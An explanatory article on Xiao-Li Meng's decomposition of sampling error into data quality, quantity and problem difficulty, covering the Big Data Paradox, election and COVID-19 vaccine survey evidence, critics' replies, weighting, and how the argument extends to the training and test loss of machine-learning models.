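# Xiao-Li Meng's data quality arguments and the trustworthiness of AI training data

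## How Meng splits a sample's error into quality, quantity and difficulty

Xiao-Li Meng's data quality arguments challenge the common belief that enough data will make up for haphazard collection. In 2018 Meng published an exact formula that splits the error of a sample average into three factors: the quality of the data, their quantity and the difficulty of the problem. Meng used it to show that an average from millions of self-selected people can be no more accurate than one from a few hundred people chosen at random. Survey researchers have since applied the formula to elections and vaccination figures. Meng and others have also applied the reasoning to machine learning, where developers train models on huge collections of text and images that are not random samples.

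Meng is a professor of statistics at Harvard University. He is also the founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Harvard Data Science Review*.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a question that the statistician Thomas Louis asked at a conference in 2015. Which deserves more trust, a survey of 1% of the population with a 60% response rate, or a non-random set of self-reported or administrative records that covers 80% of the population? As an example of the second kind of data, one US Census Bureau project uses unemployment insurance wage records, which agencies keep because the law requires them. These records cover more than 90% of the country's workforce but leave out every federal employer. Meng thinks ignoring such data would be foolish, but anyone who uses them needs some idea of how much they help, or whether they do harm.

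Survey statisticians are used to ignoring the size of the population, and Meng explains why by comparing sampling to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, a spoonful is enough to judge the flavour, however big the pot. Random selection is the equivalent of stirring, and the formula describes what happens when selection isn't random.

### The identity, step by step

Meng considers a population of N members, such as a country's eligible voters, and a dataset that covers n of them, so the sampling rate f is n/N. G is the quantity of interest. For example, G might be 1 for a person who supports a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else, which makes its population average the candidate's true support. Meng's recording indicator R is 1 for each member in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. R reflects every reason a person might be in or out of the dataset, such as a pollster's random draw,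 a refusal to answer, a decision to sign up or a rule about which employers must file.

The derivation is short.

1. The sample average is the sum of R × G over the whole population, divided by the sum of R, because R wipes out everyone outside the dataset. Dividing top and bottom by N turns this into the population average of R × G, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the population average of G gives the error: (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f.
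3. The part in brackets is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of R and G. So the error equals Cov(R, G) / f.
4. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Since R takes only the values 0 and 1 and averages f, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Call the correlation ρ and the standard deviation of G σ. The error is then ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f, which simplifies to

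sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Meng (2022), in *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, traces the covariance form of the error to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross on the bias of ratio estimators. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) also writes the error as a covariance divided by the sampling rate. Meng added the step of splitting the covariance so that quality, quantity and difficulty each get a separate factor.

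We can check the formula with a population of ten people, five of whom support a candidate. Four people answer a poll, and only one of them is a supporter, so the poll shows 25% support when the truth is 50%. Here f is 0.4, σ is 0.5 and the correlation between answering and supporting is −0.41. The formula gives −0.41 × √(0.6/0.4) × 0.5 = −0.25, which matches the poll's error.

The factor σ measures difficulty. If everyone had the same value of G, one observation would be enough. The factor √((1−f)/f) measures quantity. It falls to zero when the dataset covers everyone and grows without limit as coverage shrinks toward zero. It depends on the share of the population in the dataset, not on the number of records. Two million records may cover nearly everyone in a small country, but under 1% of eligible voters in the United States. The factor ρ measures quality. *Nonprobability Samples for Small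 Area Estimation* (2026), a review of survey methods, still uses this decomposition and describes quality as the only one of the three factors that an analyst controls.

Because the identity is algebra, it holds for any dataset, random or not, even one in which each person was certain either to take part or to stay out. It requires the recorded values to be true. Meng's 2022 comments divide this condition into two. Everyone in the dataset must belong to the population (no ineligible people in a poll of eligible voters), and the values must contain no measurement error, such as a false answer from a respondent who lies about their vote.

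### The data defect correlation and the data defect index

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It describes one dataset as it stands, and its sign gives the direction of the error. If people with high values of G are more likely to be in the dataset, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

The data defect index is the expected square of ρ, averaged over imagined repetitions of the same recording process. In a simple random sample, where every group of n people is equally likely to be chosen, ρ is positive in some draws and negative in others and averages zero. Meng's 2014 version of the index was this plain average, and he replaced it because it hid the influence of the population size. The squared version shows that influence, because for a simple random sample it equals exactly 1/(N−1), so the typical correlation is on the order of 1/√N. For a simple random sample of the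 roughly 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, the average magnitude of ρ is about 0.00005.

Random selection meets this very strict standard for every question at once, without anyone having to know the question in advance. Self-selection has no comparable mechanism. When self-selection does produce a real correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured, ρ hardly varies from one repetition to the next in a large population, so Meng uses ρ² in place of the index in calculations.

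Nobody can estimate either number from the dataset alone. Everyone in the dataset has R = 1, so R does not vary and its correlation with other variables cannot be calculated. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point. Logic also rules it out, because if the sample revealed ρ, an analyst could use the identity to calculate the exact error and subtract it, correcting a biased sample without any outside knowledge. Once the truth is known, for instance after an election, an analyst can use the identity to calculate ρ. Meng hopes that correlations recovered this way will be stable enough across similar studies to serve as a prior guess for the next one.

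### From 2.3 million respondents to 400

To put the size of a defect in familiar terms, Meng converts it into an effective sample size: the size of the simple random sample whose average would have the same mean squared error as the dataset in hand. Squaring the identity and averaging gives the dataset's mean squared error, ρ² × ((1−f)/f) × σ². A simple random sample of m people has a mean squared error of about σ²/m, if one leaves out a small correction for finite populations. Setting the two equal, σ cancels, and

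effective sample size ≈ f / ((1−f) × ρ²)

Meng's illustration comes from the 2016 US presidential election. News media reported polls at a great rate before the vote, as many as about 50 in a single day, and by his own "guesstimate" all of them together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. He assumes that everyone answers honestly, that nobody changes their mind and that nobody turns up in two polls. True support for Donald Trump is 50%. The only flaw is that Trump supporters are slightly less likely to answer: 0.95% of them do, against 1.05% of everyone else. (He chose the gap to fit a correlation that he estimated from a large survey of that election.)

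The combined poll then contains about 1.10 million supporters and 1.22 million others, so it puts Trump at 47.5%. For a yes-or-no quantity with true share p, the correlation is the gap in response rates multiplied by √(p(1−p) / (f(1−f))), which here is −0.001 × 0.5 / 0.0995, or about −0.00503. The identity gives an error of −0.00503 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025, which matches the poll's shortfall of 2.5 percentage points. The effective sample size is (1/99) × 39,600 = 400.

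So 2.3 million answers are only as accurate as 400, a 99.98% loss in effective sample size. The figure 404 also circulates because Meng's talk slides, *Big Data and Small Surveys* (2020), round the correlation to −0.005. Both figures assume an ideal sample of people who "respond fully and truthfully" (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022, *Six Statistical Senses*), whereas a real poll of 400 has refusals.

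In Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a blog post that retells the example, Trump voters are "a tiny bit less likely" to answer, by 0.001. Because only about 1% of people answer, this is a relative gap of 10%. Meng acknowledges in the paper that an "astute reader" may object that the gap is not small relative to f. The correlation looks tiny for the same reason. With a 1% sampling rate and an evenly divided population, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1 in magnitude, even if every respondent belongs to the same camp. A value of −0.005 is therefore about a twentieth of the value for a poll with no Trump supporters in it.

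The relative gap helps explain the number 400. A poll that is 2.5 points off is about as wrong as a random sample of 400 usually is, because the standard error of such a sample is 0.5/√400, or 2.5 points. Covering more of the population does not help while the relative gap persists. In another of Meng's examples, a dataset covers half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, with a correlation of 0.05. In an evenly divided population, that means recording 52.5% of one camp and 47.5% of the other. The relative gap is again 10%, and the effective sample size is again 400.

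Meng also tries a gap ten times narrower, 0.995% against 1.005%. The effective sample size rises a hundredfold to 40,000, which is good by any ordinary survey standard, but the loss is still equivalent to discarding 98% of the respondents.

### The Law of Large Populations and the Big Data Paradox

Analysts do not usually know the error of a sample average, so they report a standard error, the typical error that random sampling would produce. Dividing the identity by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives a very compact result:

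error / random-sampling standard error = ρ × √(N−1)

The formula for the error relative to the random-sampling benchmark contains the population size N but not the sampling rate or σ. Among studies that share the same nonzero average data defect correlation, this relative error grows with the square root of N, which Meng calls the Law of Large Populations.

Bias does not grow with the population at a fixed f and ρ, because the identity for the error contains f, ρ and σ but no N. The table applies the response rates from Meng's example, 0.95% and 1.05%, to populations of different sizes.

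| Population | People in the dataset | Error of the sample share | Random-sampling standard error | Error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | −2.5 points | 0.50 points | 5 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | −2.5 points | 0.16 points | 16 |
| 100 million | 1 million | −2.5 points | 0.05 points | 50 |
| 231.6 million | 2.3 million | −2.5 points | 0.03 points | 76 |

The standard error shrinks while the actual error stays the same. Meng put this more loosely on a 2020 slide, "The more voters, the higher the bias in our prediction", which is true only of bias measured in standard errors. The effective sample size is also the same in every row. As Meng's *Comments* of 2022 make explicit, a 1% sample with a correlation of 0.005 has an effective sample size of 404 regardless of how many people are in it.

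The shrinking standard error misleads analysts who read it as a sign of accuracy. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." An analyst who treats the 2.3 million respondents as a random sample would report support of 47.5%, give or take less than 0.07 points, when the true figure is 50%. The interval would have to extend about 76 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual two, to include the true figure. Cutting the correlation to 0.001 would still leave the estimate more than 15 standard errors off.

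Meng says this looks like a paradox only because people's intuitions about sample size come from random sampling. It also doesn't apply to every large dataset. He thinks nothing beats a big dataset that is as free of selection bias as a well-run random survey.

Small surveys with the same bias are less misleading because their margins of error are wider. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people has the same 10% gap in response rates. Its average is also about 2.5 points too low, but its standard error is about 1.6 points, so the usual 95% interval still contains the truth roughly two times in three, compared with never for the large survey.

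### The 1% survey against 80% of the population

The formula gives a numerical answer to Louis's question. Mean squared error depends on the product of ρ² and the quantity term, (1−f)/f, where f is the sampling rate. The survey invites 1% of the population and 60% of those respond, so its sampling rate is 0.6% and its quantity term is 0.994/0.006, or about 166. The records cover 80%, so their quantity term is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The ratio of the two terms is about 663, and its square root is about 26. The records are therefore more accurate unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If they covered 50% of the population, the factor would be about 13.

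Whether 26 is a comfortable margin depends on the survey's own correlation. Meng supposes that non-response makes this five times what a random sample of US eligible voters would typically have, or 0.00026. The records are then more accurate than the survey as long as their own correlation stays below 0.0068. He is willing to trust them because this threshold is larger than any correlation he found in the 2016 state results. At 50% coverage the threshold falls to 0.0034, which is within the range he found, and he thinks one should be less confident.

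He also argues that if similar behaviour lies behind non-response in the survey and self-reporting in the records, the records are very likely the better choice. This is less safe than it sounds, because it assumes that similar behaviour means a similar correlation, and the same behaviour can produce very different correlations at different sampling rates. If 59% of a candidate's supporters respond to the survey against 61% of others, in an evenly divided population, the survey's figure is 0.8 points too low. The records would be equally wrong if they covered 78.7% of supporters and 81.3% of others. That is the same relative gap as in the survey, and would not be unusual in an administrative file, yet the correlation is 26 times as large. Equal relative gaps produce equal bias, so the records' extra coverage does not reduce it.

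Meng's slogans favor quality more strongly than his analysis does. "Data quality is far more important than data quantity", he told the audience of the 2020 talk, and a section of the 2018 paper is titled "Compensating for quality with quantity is a doomed game". But in the comparison that opens the paper, the larger, lower-quality dataset can be the more accurate one, and at 80% coverage he expects it to be. The paper shows that error depends on the product of the quality and quantity terms, not on either alone. The slogans do have a basis in how these terms behave. The quantity term approaches zero only when a dataset covers nearly the whole population, whereas effective sample size rises with the inverse square of the correlation ρ, so a 20% cut in ρ raises effective sample size by more than 50%.

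Meng writes that a dataset has a quality only for a particular study, which depends on what the analyst wants to know, on the method and on which records go into the analysis. The 2.3 million respondents who misstate Trump's support might give an excellent estimate of the average age of voters, if age had nothing to do with whether people responded. The index is also defined for averages. Vote shares and many other summaries of a population are averages of some suitably chosen G, and Meng extends the identity to weighted averages as well. When a member of a conference audience asked in 2016 how to define the index for the largest or smallest value in a population, Meng had no general answer and listed the question as an open problem. He considered predictions about single individuals harder still and left them to a sequel.

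## What elections and vaccine surveys show, and what critics dispute

Once researchers know the true population average, they can calculate the data defect correlation, ρ, by rearranging Meng's identity:

ρ = (sample mean − population mean) / (σ × √((1−f)/f))

where f is again the sampling rate and σ the standard deviation. An election reveals the population mean, and so do official vaccination records. Researchers have used both to measure ρ in real surveys.

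### The 2016 and 2024 elections

Meng used the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey that the polling firm YouGov runs for a team of political scientists. Most of its 64,600 respondents came from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and YouGov selected them to resemble the US adult population. Meng kept the 35,829 respondents who had voted according to public records, and compared their stated choices with the results in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. He did not apply the survey's weights because he wanted to measure the defect in the raw sample.

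For Trump supporters, almost all of the 51 correlations were negative, with an average of about −0.0045. For Clinton supporters, they centred on zero. (The two sets are not mirror images, because respondents could also be undecided or back a third party.)

Meng then looked for the Law of Large Populations by plotting each state's error, measured in random-sampling standard errors, against its number of voters. On logarithmic scales, the law predicts a slope of 0.5, and without selective response the slope should be about zero. Meng estimated a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The usual 95% interval for Trump's share contained the true result only in Washington, D.C., Hawaii and Vermont, which all have few voters.

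The Clinton result looks better than it is because the survey overestimated her support in Republican states and underestimated it in Democratic ones, and these errors cancel out in the average. The intervals for her support contained the true result in 26 of the 51 places, when they should have in about 48.

The 35,829 respondents represented about 137 million voters. At that sampling rate, a correlation of −0.0045 means that the survey's estimate of Trump's share was about 14 percentage points too low. In Meng's example of 2.3 million answers that are worth only 400, nearly the same correlation produces an error of 2.5 points, because the sampling rate is 1%, almost 40 times higher. If Trump supporters were as reluctant, relative to other voters, to join the larger sample as they were to join the real one, the error would still be 14 points and the effective sample size would be about 13.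 The figure of 400 therefore assumes that ρ stays about the same even when the sampling rate is very different.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with 60,000 respondents to the same survey. The organisers built the sample by drawing adults from a large census survey and picking the most similar person in YouGov's pool for each one. Trump supporters were still underrepresented. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation between supporting Trump and being in the sample was −0.0030, two-thirds of its 2016 size, and the raw sample underestimated Trump's support in every state. Kamala Harris's supporters were slightly overrepresented, with a correlation of 0.0013.

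Two of Chooi's other results are weaker. The slope for Trump was close to 0.5 among all respondents and among likely voters, but not among confirmed voters. Chooi also reports tiny effective sample sizes for each state, such as 19 for the 4,222 respondents in Texas and 17 for the 88 in Wyoming. These figures include people who did not intend to vote or had not decided, which lowers Trump's apparent share. The formula also gives the same figures if the correlation is −0.0044 in every state, so their similarity follows from the calculation and is not a separate finding.

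Meng had hoped that old correlations would help correct new polls, and Chooi tried this. Subtracting the error implied by the 2016 average cut the typical state error for Trump from 13 points to 5. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with the same candidate and polling firm. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it samples.

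### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

The best-known test outside elections concerns COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared three online surveys with official counts of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The ranges in the table allow for a 5% error in the CDC's figures.

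| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Overestimate, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Random invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | Random invitations to households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points (11 to 17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | A standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4.2 points (1 to 7) |

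The Facebook survey put vaccine uptake at 70% by the end of May, against 53% in the CDC's figures, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April the survey of 250,000 people had an effective sample size below 10, which means its estimate was about as far off as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of ten typically misses by about 16 points. The Facebook survey's margin of error was too narrow to see on a chart. The Axios–Ipsos poll's margins were much wider and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

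Bradley and colleagues looked for the source of the difference. Facebook's weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race, and its survey overrepresented white people and graduates, who were more likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse weighted on education and race and was still far off. The researchers also reweighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, as Facebook did. The poll then overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey, so weights explain little of the gap between those two surveys. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none, but they made up only about 1% of the sample, too few to account for the rest of the gap.

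Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-four significantly overestimated the rate and five significantly underestimated it. The median error was 9.8 points.

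### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

The Facebook survey came from the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the group's members, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), responded to a preprint of the vaccine paper in *Big data, big problems*. They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy, but they object that their critics judged the survey on a task it was not designed for.

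The survey started in April 2020 as an early-warning system for local outbreaks. A sudden rise in symptoms in one county is useful to know about even if the estimated level is wrong, provided the bias changes slowly. Detecting such rises within days in individual counties requires tens of thousands of responses a day. The survey seems to have done this well. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew someone sick in their community tracked official case counts more closely than some indicators based on medical claims did.

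Comparing states is another such task. A government that wants to direct help to the states with the lowest vaccination rates needs to rank them, which it cannot do from a national average. The preprint had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, too few to include even one person from each state. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of different sizes to see how large one would have to be to rank the states as accurately as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when the survey was almost at its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

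They also use a simple model to argue that ρ can rise while the quality of the data stays the same. Suppose a population has two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as those in the first, and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. Early in the campaign, 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are vaccinated, so the true rate is 15%, but the survey gives 18%. Later the shares are 80% and 40%, so the true rate is 60%, but the survey gives 72%. The error has grown from 3 percentage points to 12, and ρ has roughly tripled, although nobody has become more or less likely to respond.

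Their third objection is that the identity assumes people report the truth, but the calculated ρ comes from the total error, whatever its cause. Suppose a population is half vaccinated, and an interviewer intimidates everyone in a perfect random sample into claiming to be vaccinated. The calculated ρ would be large without any selection. If instead only vaccinated people responded, but half of them misread the question and answered no, the survey would give the correct figure of 50%, and the calculated ρ would be zero despite extreme selection.

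Question wording could have affected the three surveys' results. Facebook and the Household Pulse asked people whether they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and "Yes, I have received the vaccine" was one of the possible answers. An embarrassed unvaccinated person could still say yes by citing a vaccinated relative. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this as one possibility among many, since nobody had tested the different wordings on the same population.

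In the published version of the vaccine paper, Bradley and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a rising ρ need not mean that people's response behaviour has changed, and that when some answers are wrong, ρ is no longer simply a correlation between responding and being vaccinated. They maintain that the effective sample size is still valid, and they are right, because it depends only on the total error. But it cannot be used to determine whether the recruitment or the questionnaire needs fixing.

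Each side is partly right about trends. When the Facebook survey began, its team advised analysts to focus on changes over time, because errors that stay constant cancel out. Bradley and colleagues reply that both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model supports that objection. In it, the true rate rises by 45 percentage points and the survey's by 54, so constant response behaviour does not produce a constant error. However, the survey gets the proportional change right, since both figures quadruple.

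### Levels, changes and gaps

A study of vaccination in India and the United States tested the disputed claims more directly. It measured the accuracy of Facebook's survey for several estimands, the quantities a study aims to learn.

Survey estimates of the overall vaccination rate were even less accurate in India than in the United States. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (final version, 2024) reports that the Facebook survey collected about 25,000 responses a week in India and overestimated first-dose uptake by 37 percentage points on average, with a median effective sample size of 2. Only 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users, and three-quarters of those users were men. Even after weighting, 74% of the sample had been to college, compared with 13% of adults. A telephone survey that selected people at random had about 2,700 respondents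 a week and was off by 14 points, for an effective sample size of 9. Random selection evidently did not prevent bias in who answered.

Changes over time came out very differently. The table shows the median effective sample sizes from the study's 2023 preprint.

| Estimand | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Overall vaccination rate | 15 | 2 |
| Change from one week to the next | 10,113 | 1,922 |
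| Proportional change from one week to the next | 18,012 | 2,929 |

The survey's estimate of the gap between men and women, which the researchers could check only in the United States, had an effective sample size of 1,999, compared with 7 for the overall rate over the same period. The survey correctly showed women ahead but understated their lead. These figures strongly support Reinhart and Tibshirani's argument that the same responses can be nearly worthless for one question and useful for another. The survey does best at estimating proportional change, as their model would suggest.

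An effective sample size of 10,113 is still less than 4% of the actual sample. It corresponds to a median error of 0.7 percentage points in a week's change. That is small compared with the 13-point error in the overall rate, but less so compared with a change of a few points. Weekly errors can also add up, so a survey can measure each week's change well but badly overstate the rise since winter. If the survey overstated every weekly change by 0.7 points, the error would grow by about 9 points in three months.

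### What weights can repair

Survey researchers usually deal with an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If graduates make up half of the respondents but a third of the population, each graduate counts as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as four-thirds. This removes the bias if, within each education group, the people who respond are like those who don't.

Meng extends the identity to weighted averages:

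weighted sample mean − population mean = ρ_w × √((1−f+CV²)/f) × σ

Here G is the quantity being measured, and ρ_w is its correlation with the product of the recording indicator and the weight. CV is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean. When the weights are equal, CV is zero and the formula reduces to the original one.

Unequal weights therefore increase the second factor, and they reduce the error only if they shrink the correlation enough to more than offset that increase. The Household Pulse had very uneven weights, with 1+CV² between 4.4 and 4.8. Because its sampling rate was tiny, this roughly doubled the second factor, so the weights had to cut the correlation by more than half to reduce the error. The Facebook survey's weights were more even, and a cut of about a sixth would have been enough.

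Matching a random sample is much harder. Among 140 million voters, random selection keeps ρ at around 0.00008, so weights would have to shrink the 2016 correlation for Trump supporters more than fiftyfold. The ideal weight is one divided by a person's probability of being in the dataset, which would make ρ_w zero on average. Researchers set that probability in a designed survey, but when people select themselves, analysts have to estimate it, usually from a few characteristics such as age and education. Small errors in the estimate can badly distort the weights. Someone with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and an estimated one of 1 in 10,000 gets ten times the proper weight. Analysts often trim the largest weights to limit this problem, but trimming brings back some of the bias.

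The weights often also omit the characteristic that matters. The 2024 election sample matched American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. Chooi shows that the survey's final weights removed most of the error, but the organisers calculated them after the election, using the actual vote. Similarly, one US polling panel began in June 2021 to weight its COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's vaccination figures, which makes ρ_w for vaccination zero by construction. Such weights cannot improve the estimate of the quantity they use, since the analyst already knows it, though they may help with related questions.

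Researchers now rely heavily on combining a large self-selected sample with a small random one. The August 2026 review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* sorts many of the methods by how they reduce ρ. One group uses the random sample to estimate each person's probability of joining the large one, then gives more weight to people who were less likely to join. Another predicts the answer from characteristics such as age and sex, then applies that model to the whole population. "Doubly robust" methods do both, and work in large samples if either the model of who joins or the model of the answer is correct. Some newer methods give the self-selected sample less influence the more its results differ from those of the random one.

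All of these methods need information from outside the self-selected sample, and the first two groups fail if selection depends on something their models leave out. The review simulated this problem using 1.5 million census records from California. A person's chance of joining the self-selected sample depended partly on income, which the methods could not use. The review set the strength of selection to match errors that other researchers had documented in real opt-in surveys. Before any correction, a sample of about 74,000 people in the typical case had a correlation of −0.029, an error of 6 points and an effective sample size of 64. In the most favourable case, the effective sample size was about 255.

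### Whether one number is enough

The measurements also show that ρ alone is a poor way to rank datasets. The typical opt-in sample in the California simulation has a correlation more than six times as large as the one for Trump supporters in 2016, yet its error is less than half as big, because it covers 5% of its population instead of 0.03%. The preprint of the Indian study reports a median correlation of 0.0040 for Facebook's survey in India and 0.0079 for its survey in the United States, and concludes that selection was more biased in the United States. But the Indian survey's error was more than twice as large, and its sample looked much less like the population. It also covered a far smaller share of adults, which by itself tends to lower ρ. Effective sample size avoids this problem because it accounts for coverage, but it still describes only one estimand.

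Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey biased on one variable is not statistically representative, which puts its other results in doubt because most have no official figure that would expose a similar error. Researchers who want to use such a survey must therefore give some other reason to trust their estimates. Reinhart and Tibshirani answer that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. They prefer the total survey error approach, in which researchers examine each source of error separately, from missing groups to confusing questions, in light of what they want to learn.

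The two positions overlap in practice. Meng's 2018 paper defines data quality relative to a particular study, and both sides want researchers to check a dataset before relying on it. They differ over how much a failure on one question should count against using the dataset for others. The Indian study shows that one failure should not rule out every other use, but the researchers could show this only because they also had official figures for the changes and the gender gap. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own example of good practice also depends on outside data. Before researchers used the Facebook survey to study COVID-19 risk and in-person schooling, a related team compared the survey's figures on school attendance with two datasets collected directly from school districts and found that they agreed well.

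## Whether the argument carries over from survey averages to trained models

Meng's 2018 paper deals with population averages and leaves predictions about individuals to a sequel. Most trained models make such predictions. For example, doctors who know a hospital's average death rate still want to know which patients are in danger. The formula therefore can't serve as a general measure of training data, but part of it still applies because developers average a model's errors when they train and test it.

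### The identity for a model's loss

Developers score each prediction with a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that they would like to minimize the average loss over the whole population. Since they have only the training data, they minimize the average loss over that data and hope it is close to the population average.

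The training loss is a sample average, so Meng's identity applies to it, with the model's loss on each case as G:

training loss − population loss = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The equation is exact for any fixed model. In it, ρ is the correlation between whether a case is in the training data and the model's loss on that case, and σ is the standard deviation of the loss across the population. If the dataset over-represents cases on which the model has low loss, ρ is negative and the training loss is lower than the average loss across the population.

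Unlike survey researchers, developers choose a model for its low loss on the training data, which pushes ρ below zero even when the data are a random sample. They avoid this problem by testing the model on cases kept out of training. But if the test cases come from the same biased source, selection still biases the test loss. A small random test set is much better. With 400 random cases, a developer can measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, however biased the training data were. Meng's argument applies fully to test sets because a test score is an average.

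The identity leaves two gaps for training sets. As with a survey, nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone. The identity also doesn't show how much better another dataset would have done, because that dataset would produce a different model, whose losses are a different G with its own ρ and σ. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) warns, without separating the two claims, that a model trained on unrepresentative examples will have a misleading training loss and will also perform badly on the target population. Only the first claim follows from the identity.

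### The undefined population of web text

An analyst surveying American voters knows roughly how large the population is, but a developer who trains a language model on web text does not, because the population might be every public web page, everything anyone has ever written, or whatever the model's users will type next year. Meng mentions a milder form of this problem in his 2022 comments, where he says that pollsters can't always specify the population of an election in advance. He adds that some methods require every member of the population to have a chance of being recorded, and that imposing this requirement defines the population an analyst can study. For a model trained on web text, the requirement would exclude private letters and company records, although users may well want help with them.

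The choice of population changes ρ even when the error stays the same. Suppose half of all pages have some feature, and a web crawl understates that share by 2.5 points. ρ is −0.017 if the crawl covers 10% of the population and −0.0016 if it covers 0.1%, so the developer's definition of the population can change the apparent data quality about tenfold.

A simpler form of the error avoids this. Before Meng splits it into three factors, the error is Cov(R, G)/f, where R is the recording indicator. Moving f inside the covariance gives

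sample mean − population mean = Cov(R/f, G)

R/f is the relative inclusion rate, which averages 1 over the population. For a group, it is the group's share of the data divided by its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the data and half of the population has a rate of 0.2. This calculation doesn't use N, so the developer needs only shares, which are easier to estimate than a count of all text. The developer must still decide what mixture of cases the model is for, because the shares have no meaning without it either.

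### Two groups and two kinds of selection

Suppose groups A and B each make up half of a population. A disease affects 20% of A and 60% of B, so the overall rate is 40%. Group A makes up 90% of the training data, but within each group the people in the data are like the people outside it.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the data | 90% | 10% | 100% |
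| Relative inclusion rate | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| True disease rate | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Disease rate in the data | 20% | 60% | 24% |

The sample average is 24%, which is 16 points too low. The covariance form gives the same error, because half of (1.8 − 1) × 20% plus half of (0.2 − 1) × 60% is −16 points. The dataset's effective sample size for the overall rate is about 9, however many people it contains.

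But a model that receives each person's group as an input learns the correct rates, 20% for A and 60% for B. More data also makes its estimates more precise. If 10% of the records are from B, the standard error of its estimate for B is about 5 points with 1,000 records and 0.15 points with a million. A model without the group as an input would learn 24% for everyone.

The correct model still has a misleading training loss. Its average squared error is 0.16 in group A and 0.24 in group B, which gives 0.168 on the training data and 0.20 in the population. The identity accounts for this gap exactly, but the model would have learned the same two rates from a perfectly balanced dataset.

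Now suppose that sick members of B are twice as likely to be in the data as healthy ones, while B still makes up 10% of the records. B has 60 sick people for every 40 healthy ones, but the data have them in the ratio 120 to 40, so the model learns a disease rate of 75% instead of 60%. More data of the same kind only brings its estimate closer to 75%. The effective sample size for the disease rate in B is about 11, no matter how many members of B take part, so Meng's argument also applies within the group. The same change slightly improves the survey estimate of the overall average, which rises from 24% to 25.5%, but makes the model's prediction for B much worse.

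Selection misleads a model when, among people with the same inputs, the chance of being recorded depends on the outcome. If that chance depends only on the inputs, a model that can use them fully need not be misled. A developer can't tell from the records for B which kind of selection occurred, and would need to know the true disease rate in B or how much more likely sick people are to be recorded.

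A developer with less information may still be able to put an upper limit on a model's average loss in its target population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) derive such a limit in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*. Their motivating example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three healthcare systems, went into national use, and later drew criticism for working poorly elsewhere. Their method gives extra weight to the losses of underrepresented patients, then multiplies each loss by a worst-case factor to account for traits that affect selection but that the developer cannot fully observe in the population.

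In tests on simulated and real medical data, Liu and colleagues found that the limit was close to the true loss. The method needs population records for at least one trait that drives selection, such as income, and population means and variances for the other traits that might. It also assumes that traits in the dataset, other than the outcome itself, explain who was selected, so it does not cover cases where illness itself makes a person more likely to be recorded.

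### When more hospitals help and when they hurt

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, brought Meng's argument into research on training data. They restate his formula in an appendix and cite his election study and the vaccine study, neither of which trained a model, as evidence that adding unrepresentative data can make a model worse. They do not calculate a data defect correlation, so their experiments test the general idea that a dataset's composition can matter more than its size, not the formula itself.

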